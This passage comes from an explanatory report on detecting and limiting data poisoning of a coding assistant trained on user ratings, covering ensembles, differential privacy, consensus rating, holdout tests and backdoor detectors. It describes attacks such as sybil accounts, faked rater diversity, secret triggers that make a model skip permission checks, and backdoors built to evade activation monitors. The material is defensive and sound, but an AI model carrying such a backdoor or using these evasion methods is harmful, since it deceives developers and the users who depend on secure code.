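In practice, voting helped against far more poisoning than any guarantee covered. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with the attack from Fu and colleagues' benchmark. In the most vulnerable case, the attack success rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.73% for the group of models. One possible reason is that each model received only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, as several earlier experiments suggest, splitting the data weakens an attack even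 though the poisoned share in each part stays the same.

The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that these methods assume the poisoned samples are few relative to the whole dataset. A guarantee also requires them to be few relative to the number of models. To guarantee protection against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need to train at least 500 models, each on about 0.2% of the corpus, and almost all of them would have to agree. This is hardly practical for pretraining a large model.

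### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to keep a calculation from revealing much about any one person in the data. It requires that adding or removing that person's data has little effect on the probability of any result:

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

Differential privacy limits how much any one contributor's data can affect the result, and a smaller ε gives a stricter limit. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) examines this as a defence against poisoning, since the limit also applies to an attacker's data.

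In the usual method for neural networks, the developer calculates how each contribution would change the weights, shrinks any change that is too large, and adds random noise to the total. Most practical versions allow a small probability that the limit on each contribution's influence won't hold.

The limit loosens quickly as the attacker adds accounts, because e^ε becomes e^(mε) for m accounts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training without the attacker would produce an assistant that skips permission checks, and ε is 0.1. One false account can raise that chance to at most 1.1%, and 20 can raise it to at most 7.4%. With 50 accounts, the calculated limit is above 100%, so there is no guarantee.

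This calculation assumes that the limit applies to people. If it applies to individual ratings, one account with 100 ratings counts as 100 people and the guarantee no longer holds. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) argues for protecting whole users, because each user usually contributes several records. It tests two methods, one of which samples a fixed number of weight changes from each user and so works much like a cap.

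In the 2019 experiments, two differentially private training methods resisted attackers who could poison only a few examples but failed when attackers could poison enough. The attacks did less damage than the theoretical limit. Differential privacy may therefore be a stronger defence than has been proven, or better attacks may exist that nobody tried.

The noise makes the model less accurate, and the limit applies to honest contributors too. Training that prevents twenty attackers from teaching the model anything about file permissions also prevents twenty security experts from doing so.

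### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Another way to limit a group's influence is to require support from outside it. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, lets users add short notes to misleading posts and rate other people's notes. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, several of whom work on the system at X, give the formula at its core:

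predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous rater u is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u, which the system infers from past ratings, and the note's slant is f_n. The system fits all these numbers together, so i_n is the approval that shared viewpoints don't explain. A note needs an i_n above about 0.40 to appear.

Suppose 90 raters with viewpoint 0.5 call a note helpful, which counts as 1, and ten with viewpoint −0.5 call it unhelpful, which counts as 0. The average rating is 0.9, but a straight line fitted through the two groups predicts that a neutral rater, with viewpoint 0, would give only 0.5. Another 900 helpful votes from the first group would not change that prediction. This simplified version ignores differences in how generously people rate and the penalties that keep the real system's estimates small.

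An attacker can still fake disagreement by giving the accounts different rating histories before they all support the same note. In a simulation, Selvam and colleagues had 100 accounts each rate 100 existing notes, and the algorithm assigned them viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4. With viewpoints in that range, fewer than ten extra ratings could push 7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. If the accounts could reach more extreme viewpoints, the share was 10.7%.

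They put the cost at $30.50 per note, mostly for ten phone plans at $3 a month. This doesn't seem to include the ratings that build up each account's history. At their price of 5 cents a rating, 100 ratings for each of the ten accounts would add $50.

These results apply only to the core formula. The live system also checks for accounts that rate alike. After the study, X added a check that recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors. If that score differs too much from the original, the note can't appear as helpful. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.

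An AI developer could similarly ask randomly chosen people to rate answers, so attackers couldn't choose what to vote on. But those people would see other users' prompts, which may be private, and they wouldn't know whether the code worked in the original project.

Requiring broad agreement also makes it easier for a minority to block good material. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. With realistic numbers of ratings per note, it left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished even when every rater was honest. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they considered helpful, it published none of the helpful notes.

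For the coding assistant, the developer would also have to decide which disagreements matter. In Community Notes, the viewpoint number usually reflects political orientation. Two programmers at opposite ends of that scale may both approve the same insecure code because neither noticed the missing permission check.

### Contributors who misreport to get their way

Some contributors who are neither careless nor hostile still exaggerate their preferences to get a model they like better. An and Du describe ordinary preference training as an implicit Borda count, an election method that scores each option by the number of rivals it beats, added up across all ballots. A voter can manipulate a Borda count by ranking a favourite's strongest rival last.

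A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. Suppose one labeller cares only about brevity and another only about security. Answer A scores 1/2 on both qualities, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on security. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against B's 3/4. If the first pretends to dislike security as much as they like brevity, A's total falls to 1/2 and B wins. The first labeller's true satisfaction then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

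Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one of the methods, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case make the result almost worthless to everyone. In their example, a labeller slightly prefers an answer that happens to have a lot of a quality nobody cares about, including the labeller. The labeller therefore claims to care intensely about that quality. This works partly because the claimed preference is as strong as all the other labellers' preferences combined.

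Making a method fully strategyproof has a high price. If there are k labellers, the worst-case result has at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, meaning the labellers' average satisfaction. The proof treats each labeller as a voter and each possible answer as a candidate, so a strategyproof training method becomes a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s, any such rule that can choose among three or more candidates must always follow the same voter. (If the rule uses chance, it can only mix rules that follow one voter with rules that choose between two fixed candidates.)

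Suppose there are ten labellers and the rule always follows the first. That labeller likes answer A slightly more than answer B, while the other nine love B and get nothing from A. Choosing A gives a total satisfaction of 1, but B would have given almost 10. More data doesn't help, because the rule would still choose A even with everyone's exact reported preferences. This is a worst case, and labellers with similar preferences would lose much less.

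Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by restricting the problem. Their method uses each labeller's choices to estimate how much that person values each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature. If a labeller wants more brevity than the median, exaggerating that preference doesn't move the median, and understating it can only move the median further from what they want. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible values.

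Those errors make the method only approximately strategyproof. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a labeller can gain by misreporting is:

κ √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, k is the number of labellers, n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, and κ is large if those comparisons leave some kinds of answer poorly tested. Quadrupling n halves the possible gain. The shortfall in welfare is at most about √(d/k) plus a term proportional to k√(d/n), so adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second, unless each labeller also makes many more comparisons.

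Several of the method's assumptions fail for a deployed language model:

- It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Developers usually train a neural network to score answers because nobody has a complete list of what people value.
- It assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently. In real text, adding a security warning makes an answer longer.
- It needs enough varied comparisons from each labeller to estimate that person's preferences. An account with five ratings provides very little information.
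- It fixes the examples in advance, but users can write prompts designed to produce answers they want to reward.
- It considers one labeller misreporting at a time. A person with twenty accounts can move the median by changing all their reports together.

A strategyproof rule removes the incentive to misreport preferences, but it doesn't protect against harmful preferences. An attacker who wants insecure code can report that preference honestly, and if enough accounts do the same, the median will favour insecure code.

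## How protected holdout sets detect poisoning

An influence bound doesn't tell a developer whether this month's model has learned to skip permission checks. To find out, the developer has to test the model on something the attacker couldn't influence. A protected holdout is test data that meets three conditions:

- **Independent origin:** someone other than the contributors wrote or collected it.
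- **No access:** contributors can't read it, add to it or change it.
- **No other use:** the developer never trains on it or uses it to decide which training data to keep.

For the coding assistant, security engineers could write programming tasks that each need a permission check and store them separately from the system that collects ratings. The scoring also has to be independent of those ratings, because a reward model trained on the month's votes might give insecure code a high score. The engineers should read the code themselves or run a program that tries to open another user's file.

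### Data that can't do the same job

Developers also test models on other kinds of data, which fail at least one of the conditions.

| Data | Independent origin? | Out of contributors' reach? | Kept out of training and filtering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of this month's ratings | No | No | Yes |
| A public benchmark | Yes | No | Hard to be sure |
| A trusted set | Not always | Yes, if well guarded | No |
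| A protected holdout | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The standard holdout set in machine learning is a random sample of the incoming data, so it is poisoned at about the same rate as the rest. In the coding example, 100 of the 160 ratings about file permissions come from the attacker, so a random tenth would contain about ten false ratings and six honest ones. A model that had learned to skip the check would match the ten false ratings, and its score would go up.

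Anyone can read a public benchmark, so an attacker can choose a behaviour it doesn't cover. The benchmark's questions and answers may also have entered the training data through the web.

A developer who filters ratings until the model does well on a trusted set of prompts can't use the same prompts to check the filter, even if they are as clean as a protected holdout. One body of verified data can supply both sets if the developer divides it first and keeps the parts separate. That takes more verified data, which is often scarce. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists limited access to clean, trusted test data among the main practical constraints on defenders.

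### Comparing the candidate with the current model

The simplest design compares the candidate with the current model before release:

1. Fix the prompts, the model settings and the scoring rule in advance.
2. Run the current model twice to see how much its results vary when nothing has changed.
3. Run the candidate on the same prompts.
4. Hold back the release if the candidate is worse by more than chance would explain.

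In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calls the second step a null test, which is necessary because models vary in their answers. He cites a study in which unchanged versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively, when researchers repeated a question.

To measure how sensitive his test was, Kaplan also fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. He found that the test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. A developer could similarly train a copy of the coding assistant on 100 deliberately false ratings to see whether the holdout set detects them.

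In a preliminary run, two of seven kinds of behaviour shifted most clearly, but the overall score didn't change. The developer should therefore report results on file permissions separately instead of averaging them with the rest.

Kaplan also tested a model that could reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until the harmful share of its training data reached 90%, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as that share rose. A holdout test should therefore cover every setting that users can choose.

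AI models scored the answers in this study. Kaplan argues that a judge's mistakes matter less in a comparison of two models, because they largely cancel out if the judge makes the same ones for both. But a judge that can't recognise a missing permission check wouldn't detect the change.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the current model writes insecure code on 5% of holdout prompts and the developer wants to detect a rise to 8%. The usual standards are a two-sided 5% level, which means that an unchanged model causes a false alarm 5% of the time, and 80% power, which means that the test detects a real rise of this size 80% of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, each model has to answer about this many prompts:

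n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here n is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,060. With only 100 prompts, the developer would expect five insecure answers from the current model and eight from the candidate. Chance often produces a gap that small, so the test would detect the rise only about 14% of the time.

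| Rise in insecure code | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 140 |
| 5% to 8% | 1,060 |
| 5% to 6% | 8,160 |
| 5% to 5.5% | 31,200 |

An attacker who added half a percentage point each month would usually pass a test with 1,060 prompts and reach 8% in six months. The developer can catch this gradual increase by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version.

The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, but both models answer the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models prompt by prompt. Some prompts are difficult for both models, and this shared difficulty then cancels out. For pass-or-fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the models differ:

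z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of prompts that only the candidate fails, and c is the number that only the current model fails. The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Suppose both models fail on 3% of prompts, only the candidate fails on another 5%, and only the current model fails on another 2%. The overall failure rates are still 8% and 5%, but the developer now needs only about 610 prompts.

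Asking for several answers to each prompt also helps, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing and averaging together can reveal differences several times smaller.

Rewording the same few prompts helps much less. Miller found that, on a reading test where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was about three times what the ordinary formula gave. Each question therefore gave only about a ninth as much information as an independent one. If the security engineers wrote 50 tasks and reworded each one 20 times, they would have 1,050 prompts, but possibly little more information than from 50 separate tasks. Kaplan used six wordings of most questions and counted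 each group of six as one unit in his statistics.

### False alarms from many checks

The developer will probably want to test for other problems as well, such as leaked passwords, false claims and flattery. If each of m independent checks has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^m

The chance of at least one false alarm is 23% for five checks, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. The developer could ignore false alarms that look like improvements, but 20 checks would still have a 40% chance of showing a problem that isn't there. The same error affects published rankings. After *evalci* (2026) corrected one public model ranking for multiple comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

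The simplest correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of checks. With 20 checks, each would have a 0.25% false-alarm rate and need about 2,010 prompts instead of 1,060 to keep the same power. Repeating any failed check on fresh prompts would usually take fewer prompts, and two false alarms in a row on the same check would happen only about 0.25% of the time. But a poisoned model could pass the second test by luck.

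Frequent releases add to the problem. If a company tested a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, a single check at the 5% level would produce a false alarm about every four days.

Retraining after each failure and releasing the first version that passes raises the risk of the opposite error, releasing a bad version. If a test has 80% power and its results are independent, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one of five equally bad versions will pass.

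### Training with and without a batch

A comparison before release can show that the candidate is worse, but not which data made it worse. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) tests new data before it enters training. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) as a defence against the spam-filter attack described earlier. In one version of that attack, the attacker's messages made up 1% of the training messages and caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate ones.

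RONI tests each new message as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five different draws, and reject the new message if the average loss is too large.

The small training set makes the effect of one message easier to see. Nelson and colleagues tried 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the attack, each 15 times. On average over the five draws, every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these figures caught all the attack messages without flagging any ordinary spam.

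RONI failed against a narrower attack that aimed to block one particular future email, because the damage didn't show up in the results on the test messages. The test messages also came from the same pool as the training data, so they were not a protected holdout. An attacker who had already poisoned the pool could have affected them.

Independently written prompts about file permissions would address both weaknesses for the coding assistant. But if the developer used these prompts to decide which data to reject, they would become a trusted set, and the developer would need different prompts for the final test.

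One rating usually has too small an effect on a language model to measure, so the developer would have to test ratings in batches. Batch testing can miss an attack that works only above a certain size, such as the 100 or so poisoned agent traces needed on τ-Bench. Suppose an attacker supplies 200 such traces, spread evenly across four batches. Adding one batch to clean data would add only 50 poisoned traces, and removing one batch from the full dataset would still leave 150. Neither test would show much change, even though the attack would work on the full dataset. Grouping contributions by subject or account age might concentrate the poison in one batch.

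### What retraining costs

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For the model with 520 billion weights and 11 trillion tokens mentioned earlier, that is about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If a processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, one training run costs about $48 million. Training the model 100 times, leaving out a different batch each time, would cost about $4.8 billion.

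Testing ratings is much cheaper. At the same assumed rates, training that model on 10,100 ratings of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $44, and 100 such runs would cost about $4,400. A developer could therefore afford to test a month's ratings in batches, but not the pretraining data. The cost of testing reinforcement learning data falls in between, because the model also has to write new answers during training.

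Several approximations reduce the cost:

- **Starting later:** The developer can resume from a saved copy of the model instead of training from the beginning.
- **Training fewer weights:** Adapters are small sets of extra weights that a developer can train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.
- **Using a smaller model:** This can mislead, because earlier experiments found that some poison had more effect on larger models and some had less.
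- **Testing half the data at a time:** If a single batch causes the problem, repeated halving can find it among 100 in seven rounds. This fails if the attack needs poison from several batches.

A developer can also estimate a batch's effect without training on it. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that loss fastest. If g_batch is the gradient for the batch and g_test is the gradient for the test prompts, one small training step on the batch changes the test loss by approximately:

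−η (g_batch · g_test)

Here η is the learning rate, and the dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If the dot product is negative, training on the batch would make the test results worse. The estimate is reliable only for small steps, so it can miss damage that builds up over many steps.

### Leaving out user feedback

The candidate may differ from the current model for reasons unrelated to ratings, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did. To isolate the effect of feedback, a developer can train a comparison model from the same starting weights, with the same settings and other data, but without the month's ratings. If the candidate writes insecure code on 8% of holdout prompts and the comparison model does so on 5%, the ratings probably caused the difference. Meta made a similar comparison for its heart score, but judged the result partly by the hearts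 users gave.

A narrower version leaves out only the ratings from new accounts. This could expose the attacker with twenty accounts if all of them were new, and the model would still learn from established users. The attacker could avoid detection by opening the accounts months earlier. A difference doesn't prove there was an attack, because honest newcomers may work on different kinds of projects.

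Training also adds random variation, because two runs on the same data can produce different models if the examples come in a different order. Suppose the rate of insecure code varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With 1,060 prompts and one run of each kind, the standard error of the difference rises from about 1.1 points to 1.8, and a gap of three points is no longer significant. Even with unlimited prompts, the gap would barely be significant. Three runs of each kind would reduce the standard error to about 1.0 but cost three times as much. This variation doesn't affect the release test, because there the developer only needs to know whether one particular candidate is worse.

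### Keeping some users on the old model

Some harm takes months to appear. For example, a program with a security hole may run normally until someone exploits the hole. To measure delayed harm, the developer can keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old model and compare their results with everyone else's.

Votes are a poor measure for this, as OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update showed. For the coding assistant, a better measure would be the number of security flaws an independent scanner finds in the finished software. The experiment isn't strictly a protected holdout, because its users are also contributors and an attacker may have accounts in both groups. This makes an independent measure especially important.

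Detecting rare problems requires large groups. Suppose a serious flaw is found within six months in 1% of projects on the old model and 1.5% on the new one. By the earlier formula, each group would need about 7,750 users with one project each, but the hypothetical developer has only about 2,000 users in total. Colleagues also share code, so the developer might have to assign whole companies to one model or the other, which would leave fewer independent units to compare.

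The users who stay on the old model miss any improvements, and the developer has to maintain two models. After several releases, the comparison also no longer shows which change caused a difference. Giving the group a model that receives every update except the training on feedback would solve that problem, but it would cost more.

### Filtering with a trusted set

A trusted set can help a developer keep poison out of the model in the first place. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, applied this idea to federated learning, in which participants send weight updates to a server. The company running the server first collects a small, clean dataset itself. Google, for example, had employees type on its phone keyboard to create one for next-word prediction. Each round of training then has four steps:

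1. The server trains on the trusted data to produce its own update.
2. It measures the cosine similarity between its update and each participant's. This is the participant's trust score, with negative values set to zero.
3. It rescales every participant's update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the participants' updates, weighted by their trust scores.

If three participants have similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, their weights are two-thirds, one-third and zero. A participant gains nothing by multiplying an update by 100, because the third step undoes the multiplication.

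Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on image classification and on recognising people's activities from phone sensors. In the standard set-up, the server had 100 trusted examples and 20% of participants were malicious. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs on which random guessing is wrong 90% of the time.

| How the server combines updates | Error without an attack | Error under an attack designed for FLTrust | Success rate of a backdoor attack |
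|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| Krum | 54% | 58% | 7% |
| Median | 25% | 82% | 96% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 20% | 2% |

FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, because the server's own data provides the reference. It withstood attacks designed for it when about 40% to 60% of participants were malicious, depending on the dataset. It still depended on honest participants for accuracy. In one test on handwritten digits, a model trained only on the server's trusted examples had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

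The trusted data also had to be representative. When 60% of the trusted examples came from one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the attack designed for FLTrust raised the error rate to 68%. At 80%, the model was no better than guessing even without an attack. A trusted set for the coding assistant would have to cover much more than file permissions.

Some other defences need more verified data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, October 2026) lists methods that assume 100, 1,000 or 10,000 clean examples. Its own method used only 22 verified images in its standard test on CIFAR-10: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons.

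SAGE uses a separate neural network, trained on a different image collection, to measure how similar two images are. It then gives each training image a poison score, which is a weighted average over the verified images, with poison counting as 1 and clean as 0. The weight of each verified image is:

e^(τ × similarity)

A larger τ gives more influence to the closest matches. If τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images, its score is 0.85. SAGE removes every image that scores at least 0.5, so it would remove this one. If the image's similarity to the poisons were 0.7, its score would be 0.42 and SAGE would keep it.

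The main tests used 50,000 training images, including 500 poisoned ones with correct labels and small changes that were hard to see. The attacks aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen photograph, and without a defence they succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and cut the success rate to 5% or less. It removed 769 to 995 images, of which 35% to 51% were clean. The cleaned models were 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points less accurate than models trained without a defence.

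SAGE was less effective against four backdoor attacks. Their success rates fell from between 90% and 94% to between 13% and 46%.

Finding the first two poisons could take much more work than checking 22 images. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an inspector would have to examine about 200 random images to come across two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. At that rate, the inspector would have to examine about 1,400 images to identify two, so the method needs a more careful inspection or a lead from an earlier investigation. The team tested the method only on images, and not against attackers who deliberately make their poisons unlike one another.

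Trusted data can also help a developer decide how strict a filter should be. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to images and measures how much a model's predictions change. Predictions tend to change less for images with a backdoor trigger than for clean ones. The developer therefore measures the change on verified clean images and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 5%, fall below it. This limits false positives, but a 5% rate could still remove about 2,500 of 50,000 clean images.

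Lin and colleagues also found that older filters often fail when some kinds of data are much rarer than others. On handwritten digits, three existing filters caught 62%, 88% and 99% of poisoned images when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest. When it was 200 times the size, none caught more than 0.1%. User feedback can be similarly uneven. In the coding example, few ratings were about file permissions.

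## What a protected holdout cannot detect

The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's release tests partly because none of them measured sycophancy. A protected holdout can miss poisoning in the same way, even if nobody has tampered with it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A holdout reveals harm only on inputs like those it contains.
2. A targeted attacker changes the model's behaviour on only a few inputs.
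3. A clean result is therefore weak evidence against targeted poisoning.

The second premise isn't always true. Several of the attacks described earlier barely affected general test scores, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason to keep the change narrow. Nearly any holdout would, however, have caught the most conspicuous of Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned models.

### How little a random sample contains

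Suppose 1 in 1,000 programming requests concerns file permissions, and the developer builds a holdout from 2,000 random requests. It will contain about two on file permissions, and the chance that it contains none is:

(1 − 1/1,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.135, or 13.5%

Even if the poisoned model fails every request about file permissions, its failure rate on the whole holdout rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. If the current model already fails 5% of the prompts, the poisoned candidate will pass the release test about 95% of the time. An unchanged model would also pass 95% of the time, because the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, so passing barely changes the odds that the model is poisoned.

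Comparing the models prompt by prompt doesn't solve the problem. If they differ only on the two permission prompts, McNemar's z is 2/√2, or 1.41, below the 1.96 needed for significance. An engineer who read every new failure might notice the missing checks. But if the poisoned model skipped the check on only 30% of permission requests, the holdout would have a 55% chance of containing no such failure.

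A random holdout sample must be very large to detect poisoning that affects only a rare subject. Detecting a rise in insecure code from 5% to 8% takes about 1,060 prompts on the affected subject. If one in 1,000 prompts is on that subject, the developer would need about 1.06 million random prompts.

### Why a secret trigger is harder still

A large enough random sample of user prompts will include any subject that users ask about, but it may never include a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger is a string of ten letters and digits, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ possibilities. An assistant that skips permission checks only when that string is present could pass tests on any number of ordinary prompts about file permissions.

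*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) explains why a backdoor need not affect ordinary scores. Small changes to a model's weights in some directions quickly increase its errors on normal inputs, while changes in other directions hardly matter. A backdoor that relied on the sensitive directions would lower the model's accuracy, and standard tests would probably catch it. Backdoors that survive testing must therefore rely mostly on the other directions, where changes hardly affect scores on an ordinary holdout. The researchers confirmed this pattern in a small model but caution that larger ones may differ.

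A backdoor's trigger can be a natural input from outside the model's usual subject, rather than an odd string. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) studied such backdoors in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, and trained one image classifier to label pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. Their poisoned models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary test images, although the backdoors worked about 90% of the time. The test images came from ten classes that didn't include fruit or vegetables, so they could not have exposed that classifier's backdoor.

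### Choosing high-risk subjects

A developer can choose holdout prompts by subject instead of at random. Security engineers can write 1,060 prompts about file permissions and test the model on that subject as thoroughly as a million random prompts would. This works well for any subject the developer has thought of, as long as the attack has no trigger.

The number of prompts needed grows with the number of subjects. With 200 subjects and a correction for 200 separate checks, each subject would need about 2,700 prompts, or roughly 545,000 in total. An attacker could still choose a subject outside those 200.

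Keeping secret which subjects the holdout covers helps. If it covers 60% of the subjects worth attacking and catches 80% of the attacks on them, an attacker who chooses a subject at random has a 48% chance of being caught. But attackers may prefer obscure subjects, such as a rarely used software library, because there are few honest ratings to counter an attack. The developer is also less likely to have written tests for those subjects.

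### Searching for triggers

A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can try unusual words, dates and formats, and may not need to guess the exact trigger. Fu and colleagues' models misbehaved when a prompt gave the year as 2026, although their poisoned examples used only 2024 and 2025. If a trigger works only in its exact form, similar inputs won't reveal it.

Software can search more systematically if it has access to the model's weights. Some tools look for a small pattern that pushes many different images into the same class, since a backdoor may provide such a shortcut. Berta and colleagues tested one of these tools, K-Arm, and several other general-purpose detectors on 14 clean and 14 poisoned models at a time. They scored each detector by Youden's J:

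J = share of poisoned models caught + share of clean models cleared − 1

A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0 on average. On models with ordinary training, K-Arm scored 0.36 on one image collection and 0 on another, probably because these backdoors had no small pattern for it to find. The best general-purpose detector scored 0.43 and 0.50. With only 28 models, a score below about 0.3 could easily be luck.

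Berta and colleagues did better by comparing a suspect model with reference models they had trained themselves, some clean and some poisoned. Their method measures how differently the suspect model and each clean reference respond to the same images, then flags the suspect if the median difference is too large. It classified 26 of 28 models correctly on each collection, a J of 0.86. The best J was 0.72 in a harder test, where some of the backdoored models had also been trained to imitate a clean model on ordinary images.

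The method takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model, and it requires clean training data and the exact training recipe. It is meant for cases where a consumer authority gives a company clean data and checks the model that comes back. A developer who trains on strangers' ratings has no clean copy of those ratings to train the reference models on.

### Looking inside the model

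Other detectors examine a model's activations, the numbers its layers calculate while processing an input, and flag inputs that produce unusual activations. These detectors can run while the model is in use, so if an attacker uses a trigger that no test contained, they might catch it then.

Keenan and colleagues compared such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each input a suspicion score, and the developer chooses the threshold score that raises an alarm. The curve plots the share of triggered inputs the detector catches against the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it, called AUC in the hospital experiment, is here the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one.

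The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion weights to give a hostile reply when a trigger was present. The table compares their method with four activation-based detectors.

| Trigger | AUROC of activation-based detectors | AUROC of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag | 0.943 to 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.454 to 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with training that disguises the activations | 0.365 to 0.910 | 1.000 |

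The second row is the most worrying for a developer who uses outside data, because an attacker can plant that backdoor just by supplying examples. Disguising the activations requires control of the training formula, which contributors don't have.

The new method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how its error on each input rises and falls, without using activations. Errors on clean inputs tend to move together with errors on a trusted set because the model processes both in similar ways, while errors on triggered inputs move differently.

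This takes about 12 seconds per input on a powerful graphics processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Checking a million requests a day would require about 140 such processors running continuously, even for this small model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only on inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of a million daily requests contain the trigger, and the detector catches all ten but also flags 1% of the clean requests. The developer would have to investigate about 10,000 false alarms along with the ten real ones.

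### How researchers test backdoor defences

Published results may also make these defences look better than they are. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. Only 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and only nine papers measured how well hidden the attacks were.

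The same criticism applies in part to Keenan and colleagues' results. The new method perfectly detected the disguised backdoor in their table, but that backdoor was trained to evade an activation-based detector. The result therefore doesn't show how well the new method would work against an attacker who had prepared for it.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, and the results varied greatly with the dataset, the type of model and the trigger. Meta-Sift, a method that selects clean training data, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs. It cut the attack success rate to less than 1% and kept accuracy at around 71%. On the smaller CIFAR-100, models trained with it averaged only about 13% accuracy even without an attack. In ten repeats of one experiment, the attack success rate fluctuated widely under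 more than half of the defences.

These experiments covered only images and used each defence's default settings, which Abad and colleagues acknowledge probably made some defences look worse than they are. The figures therefore don't show how well a detector would work on a coding assistant. The developer would have to plant test backdoors in copies of the assistant to find out.

### Reusing and leaking the holdout

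A holdout becomes less reliable when the developer uses its results to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random numbers in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

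A simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that was over 63% accurate on the holdout. This result was false. Each attribute had only an accidental correlation with the holdout labels, about 0.015 on average, but together they produced the false result by shifting the classifier's total towards the right answer by about 7.6, compared with a random spread of about 22.

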